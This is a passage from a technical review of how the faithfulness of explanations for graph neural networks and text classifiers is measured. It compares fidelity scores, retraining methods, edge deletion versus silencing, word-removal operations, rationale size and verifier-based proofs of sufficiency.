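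The cap also makes the necessity score somewhat sensitive to the rationale's size. Suppose the model relies on 20 words. If the rationale contains only these words, all ten deleted words matter. If it also contains 20 irrelevant words, only about five of the ten matter, and the score will usually fall. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model and a correct ranking of the elements. Under these conditions, the score rises as the selection grows to cover the most influential group, and eventually falls. Small amounts of padding can still go undetected. In this example, adding ten irrelevant words to a rationale of ten important words doesn't change the expected number of important words deleted.

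To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of an explainer's output with noise and checked whether each score ranked the noisier versions lower. The table shows rank correlations for tests that delete the selected part of an image; a correlation of −1 is perfect. The explainers are Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad Squared, and the datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain small photographs.

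| Explainer and dataset | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possible trouble in retraining. F-Fidelity was the only score with the right sign in that case. Robust fidelity matched F-Fidelity in the other two rows without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was not always necessary.

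On these images, all four methods ranked the explainers perfectly in the sufficiency test, which keeps the selected part and deletes from the rest. Sufficiency tests are therefore not always the ones that distribution shift damages most, though they were on a set of sensor readings from boilers. There, all four methods did well at the deletion test, but on the sufficiency test, where 1 is perfect, ordinary fidelity scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, robust fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86.

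The assumed order may be wrong, because adding noise makes an explanation worse only if it was good to begin with. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong regions on CIFAR-100, random pixels could be an improvement, and a sound test would then produce a different order from the assumed one.

### Is the retrained model still the one being explained?

The main objection to retraining is that it changes the model. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on "tedious mess" and ignores "dreadful", which often appears in the same reviews, so "tedious mess" is a faithful rationale. ROAR would delete such phrases from all the reviews and train a new classifier, which could learn to use "dreadful" instead. Accuracy would hardly change, and the faithful rationale would look uninformative. An unfaithful rationale can also look informative, as with L2X, if the new classifier needs a word that the original one ignores.

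*GInX-Eval* replies that without fine-tuning, the effects of lost information can't be separated from those of distribution shift. It also proposes its method for checking other scores and known rationales, not for routine use. This is reasonable, but a retrained model's accuracy mainly shows whether the remaining data still predict the true label, which in GraphFramEx's terms explains the phenomenon better than the model.

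F-Fidelity is less exposed to the objection because its copy starts from the original model, is trained with random deletions and is the same for every explainer. The copy should also give the same predictions as the original on whole inputs, but this isn't enough to show that it relies on the same evidence. Two classifiers can agree on every whole review and rely on different words, and training with random deletions encourages a model to spread its reliance over several pieces of evidence.

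Another option is to train the original model on reduced inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that tests of text explanations should use inputs that are in-distribution for the model, whereas earlier tests mostly deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. They build on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of social alignment, which is about whether an explanation means what people take it to mean. Someone who sees "tedious mess" beside a sufficiency score assumes that the score reflects what the classifier learned about those words, rather than how it reacts to a nearly empty review.

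If developers include masked reviews throughout the classifier's training, the model under test is also the model in use, and the objection no longer applies. But they have to plan for this before training, so it can't help explain an ordinary classifier that is already deployed. Masking may also change which words the classifier uses. For a deployed classifier, light perturbation seems the best choice, because the original model makes every prediction and the inputs stay fairly close to its training data.

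### Bad rationales that can still score well

Each remedy deals with unfamiliar inputs, but a rationale can be bad for other reasons.

| Remedy | Model that makes the predictions | Main extra cost | Bad rationale that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity | original | about 50 runs per score | correct part plus padding |
| OAR | original | training an autoencoder | the whole graph |
| Generated proxy graphs | original | training a generator | a part that occurs beside the real evidence |
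| ROAR | a new model per explainer | full retraining | evidence that only the new model uses |
| GInX-Eval | fine-tuned at each deletion level | repeated fine-tuning | evidence that only the fine-tuned model uses |
| F-Fidelity | one fine-tuned copy | one round of fine-tuning | correct part plus a little padding |

Light perturbation also leaves most of the real evidence in place even when the rationale misses it. Suppose the 20-bond molecule has two mutagenic groups of four bonds each. Either group is enough for a probability of 0.90, and the model gives 0.30 when neither is intact. An explainer selects four irrelevant bonds. With a tenth of the other bonds deleted at random, at least one group survives intact in 88 per cent of the samples, so the robust Fid− is 0.07, which looks good even though the rationale contains no evidence. The robust Fid+ of these bonds is 0, so reporting both scores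 would expose the mistake.

Reporting both is not always enough for self-explaining models. In the coloured-node example from the previous section, the model counts red and blue nodes but gives a single green node as its rationale. Robust fidelity deletes only edges, which this model ignores, so the green node would get a perfect robust Fid− however many times the test ran. Its robust Fid+ would be 0 because it has no edges to delete, but two red nodes, which do explain the label, would get the same scores. A version that deleted nodes could expose the code, but if it deleted only a tenth of them, it would rarely overturn a clear majority. The Extension Sufficiency Test deletes much more, which makes it better at finding such codes but also brings back the risk of false alarms from unfamiliar inputs.

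## What does it mean to remove an edge or a word?

Fid+ measures how far a prediction falls when the rationale is removed, but there is more than one way to remove something from a neural network's input. In a molecule, one can delete a bond from the graph and run the GNN on what is left, or silence the bond by keeping it and setting the messages along it to zero. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares deletion and silencing and shows that they can give the same rationale different scores.

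### Two answers at one node

Suppose a GNN gives a weight of 1/3 to each message a node receives from its neighbours *a*, *b* and *c*. Deleting the edges from *a* and *b* leaves the node with one neighbour, so the GNN recomputes the weight of *c*'s message as 1. Silencing those edges sets their messages to zero but keeps all three neighbours, so *c*'s weight is still 1/3.

If the messages are the numbers 3, 6 and 9, the two operations move the node in opposite directions.

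| | Weight of *c* | Node receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 1/3 | 6 |
| *a* and *b* deleted | 1 | 9 |
| *a* and *b* silenced | 1/3 | 3 |

If a higher number makes the predicted class more likely, Fid+ is negative under deletion and positive under silencing.

For a GNN that adds up weighted messages, the gap between the two operations after one layer is

$$\Delta = \sum_{u\ \text{kept}} \big(w'_u - w_u\big)\,m_u,$$

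where *m_u* is the message from neighbour *u*, *w_u* is its original weight and *w′_u* is its weight after deletion. In the example this is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6. The messages from *a* and *b* add nothing in either case, so the whole gap comes from the neighbour that nobody removed.

### When deletion and silencing agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final numbers at the nodes:

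- Adding a message of zero never changes the total. This holds for a sum but not for a mean, because each zero still counts in the denominator.
- The weights of the remaining messages do not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the remaining messages are the same. Their weights are the same too, and the extra zeros change nothing, so every node enters the next layer with the same features.

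GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages with a weight of 1. GCN divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of connections, including a self-loop), and deleting an edge changes those degrees. GATv2 weights messages by attention, using a softmax that makes the weights at each node sum to 1, so deleting a neighbour redistributes its weight to the others.

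Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on a small graph with untrained models, removing every possible set of edges in turn. GraphSAGE is another kind of GNN.

| Model | Zeros change nothing | Other weights stay fixed | Largest gap in a class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

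A large change in the weights can produce a small gap. For example, if the remaining messages are 1 and −1 and both gain the same extra weight, the changes cancel.

### Crossing the two operations

Explainers also remove parts of the input while they search for a rationale. The PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer multiplies each message by its mask weight after normalisation, which is a gradual form of silencing. A user who then deletes the selected bonds to compute Fid+ is testing the rationale with a different operation from the one used to find it.

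To measure how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked each graph's edges twice using Integrated Gradients, which gradually turns every edge up from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. For one ranking, they turned up the edges before the GNN computed its degrees or attention, as in deletion. For the other, they turned up the finished messages, as in silencing.

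They then scored both rankings with both operations. They removed the top 10 per cent of directed edges, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 50, and recorded the fall in the predicted class's score before the softmax (its logit). The area under this curve, *F*, is larger if the top-ranked edges matter more. Two differences summarise the results:

$$C_{\mathrm{del}} = F_{\mathrm{del,del}} - F_{\mathrm{sil,del}}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{sil}} = F_{\mathrm{sil,sil}} - F_{\mathrm{del,sil}}.$$

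The first subscript is the operation that built the ranking, and the second is the operation that scored it. Each *C* is the lead of the ranking built with the same operation that scores it. If the scoring operation did not affect the comparison, one ranking's lead would be the other's deficit, and the two values would sum to zero.

The experiment covered nine datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and GNN. The nine combinations with GIN served as controls, and in these the two operations agreed to within 0.00001. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded classifiers that had learned too little, which left 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2. The sum was reliably above zero in 10 of them, and in nine, each ranking did best under its own operation. The table shows five of the 11.

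| Dataset and model | *C*_del | *C*_sil | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On the artificial dataset Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking won both tests, but by only 0.11 under deletion, compared with 1.24 under silencing. BA-2Motifs, also artificial, is the exception to the ten. Its sum could not be distinguished from zero, and it went from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

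A ranking is likely to do well in the test it was built for, so a benchmark that only deletes edges can favour an explainer mainly because that explainer deletes edges too.

The results also depended on what the researchers measured and what they removed. When they used the probability instead of the logit, BA-2Motifs showed a clear dependence on the scoring operation and another dataset, SPMotif, no longer did. A GNN represents each bond as two directed edges, so removing one of them can block the message from nitrogen to oxygen but leave the one from oxygen to nitrogen. When the researchers removed both edges together, each ranking did best under its own operation in all 11 combinations. Removing both seems the better choice for molecules, because a chemical bond can't exist in only one direction.

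The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. Di Mauro and colleagues built one version of its mask for each operation, and each version did best under its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations. Noise may partly explain this, because repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not settled after 1,600 training steps.

Di Mauro and colleagues also took finished rankings from the PyTorch Geometric version and scored each one under both silencing and deletion. The logit scores differed in seven of the 11 combinations, with silencing giving the larger score in five and deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, silencing gave the larger score when measured by logit, but deletion did when measured by probability. They call these checks exploratory. The results support the claim that the operation changes the score, but not a general rule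 that learned masks score best under the operation used to build them.

In the main experiment, all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from the effect of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues also chose the logit as their main measure after an earlier run, which they discarded, but before seeing these results.

They don't consider either operation correct in general. Deletion can create chemically impossible molecules, and silencing can produce internal states that never occurred in training. The choice should depend on the question being asked. Deletion suits a chemist who asks what the model would predict for a molecule without a certain bond. Silencing seems closer to asking which messages the model used for this particular prediction, because it leaves the other messages at their original weights, at least in the layer where it acts.

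### Ways to remove a word

Text researchers can choose from even more operations. The table shows the input a model would receive after someone removes "tedious" from "a tedious mess".

| Operation | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "a mess" |
| Padding | "a", the filler that normally evens out short texts, "mess" |
| Mask token | "a", a symbol for a hidden word, "mess" |
| Zeroed embedding | "a", a row of zeros, "mess" |
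| Attention mask | all three words, but no other word can draw on "tedious" |
| Sampled replacement | "a total mess", "a hot mess" and so on, with the predictions averaged |

Deleting "tedious" shortens the text and puts "a" next to "mess", while the other operations keep every word in its place. Attention masking is usually closer to deleting an edge than to silencing, because most models apply the mask before the softmax, which then redistributes the attention that "tedious" received among the remaining words.

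*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compares five of these operations, leaving out padding. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in each way and measured the accuracy of two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets. They treated higher accuracy as a sign that the reduced text was more familiar to the model.

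The attention mask and the mask token did best. With BERT on short film-review sentences, zeroed embeddings were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same sentences, deletion scored up to 4.7 points lower than the attention mask. Sampled replacements regularly scored more than ten points below the best operation.

That last result is odd, because sampled words make the most natural text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) recommends them for this reason and reports that they identify important words better than zeros or an unknown-word token. It leaves out the mask token because that token never appears in a classifier's own training.

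The two findings may be compatible. Suppose a language model fills the gap in "a ___ mess" with "total" half the time, "hot" 30 per cent of the time and "beautiful" 20 per cent of the time, and the classifier gives "negative" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.77. The word "beautiful" lowers it by adding evidence that the original text never contained. If someone removes 80 per cent of a review, the language model writes most of the new one, which may express a different opinion. Low accuracy could then come from this new evidence, even if the text resembles the classifier's training data.

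Training the classifier on reduced texts nearly eliminated the differences between the removal operations. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words randomly removed. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. They didn't test sampled replacements in this experiment because training with them is too slow. Even when average accuracy is similar, the operations can give the same rationale different scores.

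Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show that the choice of removal method can change how a rationale is judged. Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deleting the other words gives 0.72, so the rationale keeps 79 per cent of the difference. Replacing them with words from other texts gives 0.61, so the rationale keeps 39 per cent.

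Basu and Chakraborty also count how often a rationale beats random selections of the same size. For Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, rationales chosen by attention on e-SNLI won 86.4 per cent of these comparisons when words were deleted and 42.6 per cent when they were replaced. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, both operations gave a win rate of about 77 per cent. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching operations moved the win rate across 55 per cent, their threshold for positive evidence.

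Neither deletion nor replacement is always the stricter test. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's rationales did better under word replacement (91.8 per cent) than under deletion (71.3 per cent).

A removal method that works for one kind of model can also fail for another. With GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, attention rationales for short review sentences won 59.8 per cent of comparisons under deletion but only 13.4 per cent with padding. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low padding result to degenerate outputs, so it may reflect the padding more than the quality of the rationales.

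### Filling the gaps with noise

Removing node features raises a similar problem, because a GNN requires a value for every feature. Researchers often replace removed features with zero, but zero can be evidence too. *Zorro* gives the example of a model that predicts class 1 if the features of four nodes sum to zero or more. With every feature set to zero, the model predicts class 1, so an empty rationale looks sufficient. If one unselected node has a feature of −1 instead, the prediction changes.

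The paper's alternative is RDT-Fidelity, named after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed without too much distortion. It keeps the selected features, fills in the others at random many times and measures how often the predicted class stays the same:

$$\mathrm{RDT}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y\big(X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M)\big)=\hat y(X)\big].$$

*X* is the table of node features, and *M* has a 1 for each selected entry and a 0 for the rest. *Z* contains random values, drawn for each feature from the values it takes elsewhere in the dataset. The experiments use 100 random draws of *Z*.

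Switching from zeros to noise can reverse a comparison. The table gives results for a GNN with attention on Cora, a network of scientific papers. PGM-Explainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to find the important nodes.

| Rationale from | Same class with zeros | Same class with noise |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| nothing selected | 0.22 | 0.18 |

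The last row is needed to interpret the others. On PubMed, a similar network, an empty rationale scores 0.42 with noise, so a score of 0.50 would mean little there.

*BAGEL* says that drawing from the dataset's own values keeps the inputs in distribution. This is true of each feature separately, but independent draws can produce impossible combinations. For example, if an atom has one feature for carbon and another for nitrogen, the noise could mark it as both or neither. RDT-Fidelity also leaves every edge in place, so it can't test whether the edges outside a rationale matter. *BAGEL* recommends removing nodes and edges instead when the features come from another network and have no individual meaning.

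### Removing part of a word

The usual tests treat every selected word alike. If one explainer assigns an importance of 0.9 to "tedious" and 0.8 to "mess", and another assigns them 0.5 and 0.9, both select the same two words and get the same score.

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) instead erase some of the numbers that represent each word. For soft sufficiency, they keep each number with a probability equal to the word's importance and set the others to zero. If 768 numbers represent a word with an importance of 0.9, they keep about 691. For soft comprehensiveness, they keep each number with a probability of one minus the importance, which leaves about 77. They then compare the new prediction with the original one and normalise the result against an empty input.

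One test of the scores is how often each gave a better result for an explainer's importances than for random ones. Across four datasets and five explainers, the rate was 52.9 per cent for soft comprehensiveness and 39.4 per cent for the ordinary version. For soft and ordinary sufficiency, it was 46.2 and 34.9 per cent. The soft scores are better by this measure, but soft sufficiency still favoured the explainer less than half the time. The experiment can't show whether the score is poor or these explainers are often no better than random.

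Soft scores also depend on the scale of an explainer's importances. Halving every importance leaves the ranking unchanged, but soft sufficiency then keeps only half as many numbers. The scores also test the importances of all the words, while a user usually sees only the top few. Zhao and Aletras treat the number of words shown as a matter of presentation. But in an extracted rationale, the selected words are the explanation, so they need a separate test.

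### When a soft mask becomes hard

Cutting a soft mask down to a rationale can change its result. Suppose the difference between a model's two class scores is −2.6, plus 0.6 for each of four bonds in a molecule and 0.15 for each of the other 16.

| Input | Difference in class scores | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 bonds | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Soft mask: four bonds at 1, the rest at 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
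| The four bonds alone | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The soft mask preserves the predicted class. Thresholding it at 0.5 changes the class because this removes the 16 weaker bonds, which still contributed a total of 1.08 under the soft mask.

With a GCN or GATv2, this can happen even if every weight is 0 or 1. In the example with three neighbours, masking *a* and *b* gives the node a value of 3. Running the GNN on the extracted subgraph, which no longer contains *a* and *b*, gives the node a value of 9.

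*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) recommends running the model on the final subgraph and moving to the next-best explanation if the predicted class has changed. It also warns against setting the threshold from the size of the known correct pattern, because this gives the explainer part of the answer. *Zorro* sets the threshold this way for competing methods on an artificial dataset, taking their top five nodes because the planted pattern has five, and acknowledges that this helps them.

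Converting edge scores to node scores can also change the ranking. To compare explainers that score edges with those that score nodes, *Zorro* and *BAGEL* divide each edge's weight equally between its two nodes. A node with five edges of weight 0.3 then gets 0.75, while a node with a single edge of weight 0.9 gets 0.45.

### What to report with a score

For someone else to interpret a faithfulness score, the evaluation has to state:

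- the operation, including what the model recomputes and what fills the gap
- the output measured (class, probability or logit), and whether it refers to the predicted class or the true one
- the unit removed, such as a directed edge, a whole bond, a node or a token
- the rule that turned a soft mask into a rationale, and whether the score comes from before or after that step
- the operation that the explainer used to build the rationale
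- the score of a random selection of the same size, and of an empty one if the test measures sufficiency

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend testing both deletion and silencing when the question doesn't determine which to use. Basu and Chakraborty likewise recommend at least two operations for text and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty about the rationale. Reports should show the result for each operation separately. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, an attention mask and a mask token, which reduces the influence of any one operation. But if a rationale's Fid+ were 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 under the three, the average of 0.23 would hide that its necessity depended almost entirely on the choice of deletion.

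## How small can a faithful rationale be?

Two models with two inputs each show how size and faithfulness can conflict. Every input is 0 or 1. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are. Removing an input can only mean setting it to 0, so there is no removal operation to choose. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1, and the fidelity scores are as follows.

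| Model | Rationale | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | one input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | both inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | both inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under OR, each input is sufficient by itself, but neither is necessary because the other would produce the same output. OR therefore has two minimal sufficient rationales of one input each, and a rationale that is also necessary must include both inputs. Under AND, both inputs are necessary, and neither is sufficient by itself.

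Under both models, Fid_Δ is highest for the rationale that contains both inputs. An explainer that maximised it would therefore give the same rationale for OR and AND, and a user couldn't tell from it which rule the model follows. A list of every minimal sufficient rationale would show the rule, giving "the first or the second" for OR and "the first and the second together" for AND. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that the full set of such rationales is enough to reconstruct any logical formula.

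The list can be very long, though. In the earlier coloured-node example, the graph has 40 red nodes and 30 blue ones, and any 30 of the red nodes guarantee label 0. This gives about 848 million minimal rationales. Showing only one of them would wrongly suggest that its 30 nodes matter more than the other ten red nodes.

### Padding that doesn't lower the score

A rationale can also be larger than it needs to be, and necessity scores often don't reflect this. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for Fid+ and robust Fid+ with a graph whose nodes form a line, u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ. A one-layer GNN labels u₁, so only the message from u₂ can affect the result. A good rationale contains only the edge from u₂ to u₁, while a bad one contains the whole line.

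Deleting either rationale cuts u₁ off from u₂, so both get the same Fid+. Robust Fid+ is equally likely to delete the one edge that matters however many other edges the rationale includes.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, *b*, from every rationale. If a rationale *S* contains *r* relevant edges, the chance of deleting at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{|S|-r}{b}\Big/\binom{|S|}{b},$$

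which falls as irrelevant edges fill up the rationale. The table applies this to the earlier 20-bond molecule, where breaking any of four bonds lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.90 to 0.30.

| Rationale | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ (10% deleted) | Two bonds deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 4 relevant bonds | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 4 relevant, 4 irrelevant | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 4 relevant, 12 irrelevant | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
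| all 20 bonds | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The number *b* can't be a percentage of the rationale, because larger rationales would then lose more edges and the penalty would disappear. If *b* is a percentage of the input graph, the result depends on the graph's size even when the rationale stays the same. For a rationale of two edges, one of them relevant, ten per cent of a 10-edge graph is one edge, which removes the relevant edge half the time. Ten per cent of a 20-edge graph is two edges, which always removes it. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base *b* on the average graph size in the dataset.

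The correction was tested on GSAT's rationales for the artificial graphs in Motif2, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100. When the rationale grew from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, while the corrected score fell from 54 to 34.

Their budget was 30 per cent of the average graph. In a graph of average size, that deletes all of the smaller rationale and a third of the larger one. A rationale can therefore still be padded without penalty up to the size of the budget. At the same setting on the mutagenicity dataset, where molecules average 31 bonds, the budget *b* would be about nine bonds, so a rationale of four relevant bonds could gain five irrelevant ones without penalty.

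A smaller budget detects padding sooner but can penalise repeated evidence. Suppose another molecule has two mutagenic groups of four bonds each, and either group is enough for the prediction. A rationale containing both groups has no padding, but deleting two of its eight bonds at random breaks both groups in only 57 per cent of cases. It therefore scores 0.34, below the padded eight-bond rationale in the table. A low corrected score can therefore mean that the rationale contains either irrelevant edges or repeated evidence.

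### When every edge affects the output

These corrections assume that some edges are irrelevant. In an injective GNN, which gives different outputs to different inputs, every edge whose information can reach the prediction is relevant. Researchers value injectivity because a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that strictly faithful rationales are uninformative when the model is injective. If the model classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful rationale is the whole graph, and if it classifies nodes using *L* layers, the only one is everything within *L* steps of the node. A rationale that omits any of these edges fails strict sufficiency, because deleting the edge would change the output at least slightly. The strictly faithful rationale is therefore the same whatever the model has learned,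 so it contains no information about the model beyond its number of layers.

The proof covers two-class problems and tests that only delete elements. For node classification, it also requires messages to travel only between neighbours. The most important assumption is probably that change is measured as a difference in probability or a distance between whole predictions, so a fall from 0.9000 to 0.8999 counts as a failure. If only a change of class counted, a small rationale could pass. A trained network may also fail to be injective, for example if it gives one input feature a weight of zero.

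Azzolin and colleagues point out that one can give up strict faithfulness and look for a rationale that is faithful enough but smaller than the full computation graph. Suppose four bonds in a molecule each change the probability by 0.10, the other sixteen each change it by 0.001, and the changes add up. Strict faithfulness requires all 20 bonds, but with a tolerance of 0.02 the four bonds are sufficient, because the other sixteen together change the probability by only 0.016. The theorem is a good reason to state the tolerance, but it isn't an argument against small rationales in general.

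### Padding that changes between training runs

Self-explaining GNNs trained from different random seeds can return different rationales for the same input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace this to redundancy, which they attribute to weak constraints on the size of the rationale. According to *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, extractors give importance to irrelevant features when the size limit leaves room for them.

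Padding could make the rationales from two training runs differ even when both models rely on the same bonds. Suppose both runs find the four relevant bonds in the 20-bond molecule, but the size limit allows eight. If each run fills the other four places at random from the 16 irrelevant bonds, the two rationales will share only one of these on average, and so agree on five bonds out of eight.

Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is difficult to eliminate but that a simple ensemble can reduce its effects. In the example, if ten runs were combined, the relevant bonds would appear in all ten rationales and each irrelevant bond would appear in 2.5 on average, so a majority vote would usually remove the irrelevant bonds.

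Runs can also disagree when their rationales contain no padding. If a molecule has two mutagenic groups, one model might learn to rely on the first and another on the second. Their rationales could both be compact and faithful but have nothing in common. Combining them would produce a rationale that contains both groups and is faithful to neither model. Anyone using an ensemble to explain a deployed model should therefore first test the combined rationale on that model alone.

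### Comparing rationales of different sizes

A rationale that is smaller, more sufficient and more necessary than another is clearly better. Usually, though, the larger rationale scores higher, and it is better only if the higher score justifies the extra size.

In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) let the rationale's length vary between texts, up to the fixed length of the rationales they compare it with. For film-review sentences averaging 18 words, the limit was 20 per cent, or three to four words. Their method ranks the words, masks the top one, then the top two and so on, and keeps the length that changes the model's prediction most. It can choose the ranking method for each text in the same way.

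When only the ranking method was selected, the rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those from each of six fixed methods on all four datasets, and significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. The comprehensiveness result is weak evidence because the selection procedure picks the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The sufficiency result is more convincing because the procedure didn't use sufficiency to pick rationales.

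The cap makes the comparison fair to the fixed-length methods, but the method doesn't search for the shortest adequate rationale. If masking one, two or three words lowers the probability by 0.40, 0.58 and 0.59, the method keeps three words, although the third adds only 0.01. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried stopping once the gains became small, and their results got worse. This is unsurprising, because the scores increase with larger changes and don't take brevity into account. A user who wants a short explanation could instead require a drop of, say, 0.55 and take the shortest length that reaches it, which here is two words.

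### From one reduced input to all of them

Fid− tests a rationale with one reduced input, and robust Fid− with a few dozen. Another approach is to define sufficiency over a whole range of inputs and try to prove it. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions, all of which require the predicted class to stay the same when the features in *S* keep their values:

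- A baseline sufficient reason has to work when every other feature takes a fixed value, such as zero or the mask token.
- A probabilistic sufficient reason has to work with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features take random values from a chosen distribution.
- A robust sufficient reason has to work for every value the other features can take within a distance ε of the original input.

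In symbols, the robust version requires

$$\hat y(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \hat y(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\epsilon,$$

where the input on the left takes the features in *S* from the original *x* and all the others from *z*.

Random sampling can support a probabilistic reason but can't prove a robust one. If one filling in a thousand changes the class, a test with 100 random fillings has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no such case. The rationale would still be a good probabilistic reason at δ = 0.05, because the class stays the same for 99.9 per cent of fillings. But a probabilistic reason isn't enough if rare failures matter, as they might in a safety-critical system.

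Proofs usually establish that a rationale is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped, but a minimal rationale may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a model outputs 1 if its first input is 1, or if its second, third and fourth inputs are all 1. When all four are 1, the smallest sufficient reason is the first input alone. A search that tries to drop the first input before the others will drop it, because the other three are enough. It then can't drop any of those, so it stops with a rationale of three inputs instead of one. If it had tried any other input first, it would have found the smallest rationale.

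Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest reason is hard for ReLU networks, a common type. The baseline version is NP-complete, even though checking one candidate takes only one run of the network. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The probabilistic and robust versions are thought to be harder still, partly because even checking one candidate can be difficult.

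Accepting an approximately smallest reason doesn't make the problem much easier in the worst case. For an input with *n* features, it is also intractable to guarantee a robust reason within a factor of roughly √*n* of the smallest size. For a 784-pixel image, √*n* is 28, so if the smallest reason had ten pixels, even guaranteeing one of at most 280 would be roughly at the limit. These results concern how worst-case difficulty grows with *n*. Heuristics can still do well on ordinary inputs, but without a guarantee.

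### How a verifier proves sufficiency

A neural network verifier calculates limits on a network's outputs when its inputs can vary. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use one to find minimal robust reasons. The standard search starts with every feature in the rationale and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature only if the verifier can prove the remaining ones are still sufficient. A 784-pixel image therefore needs 784 checks, each of which can be slow on a large network.

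Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges wide enough to include everything the original could output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

Their simplified example has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. The input (0, 1, 1) gives scores of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, the verifier lets the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes twice the first input plus twice the second plus the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges to the outputs gives the first row of this table.

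| Inputs held fixed | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| second and third | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| third only | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| third only | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

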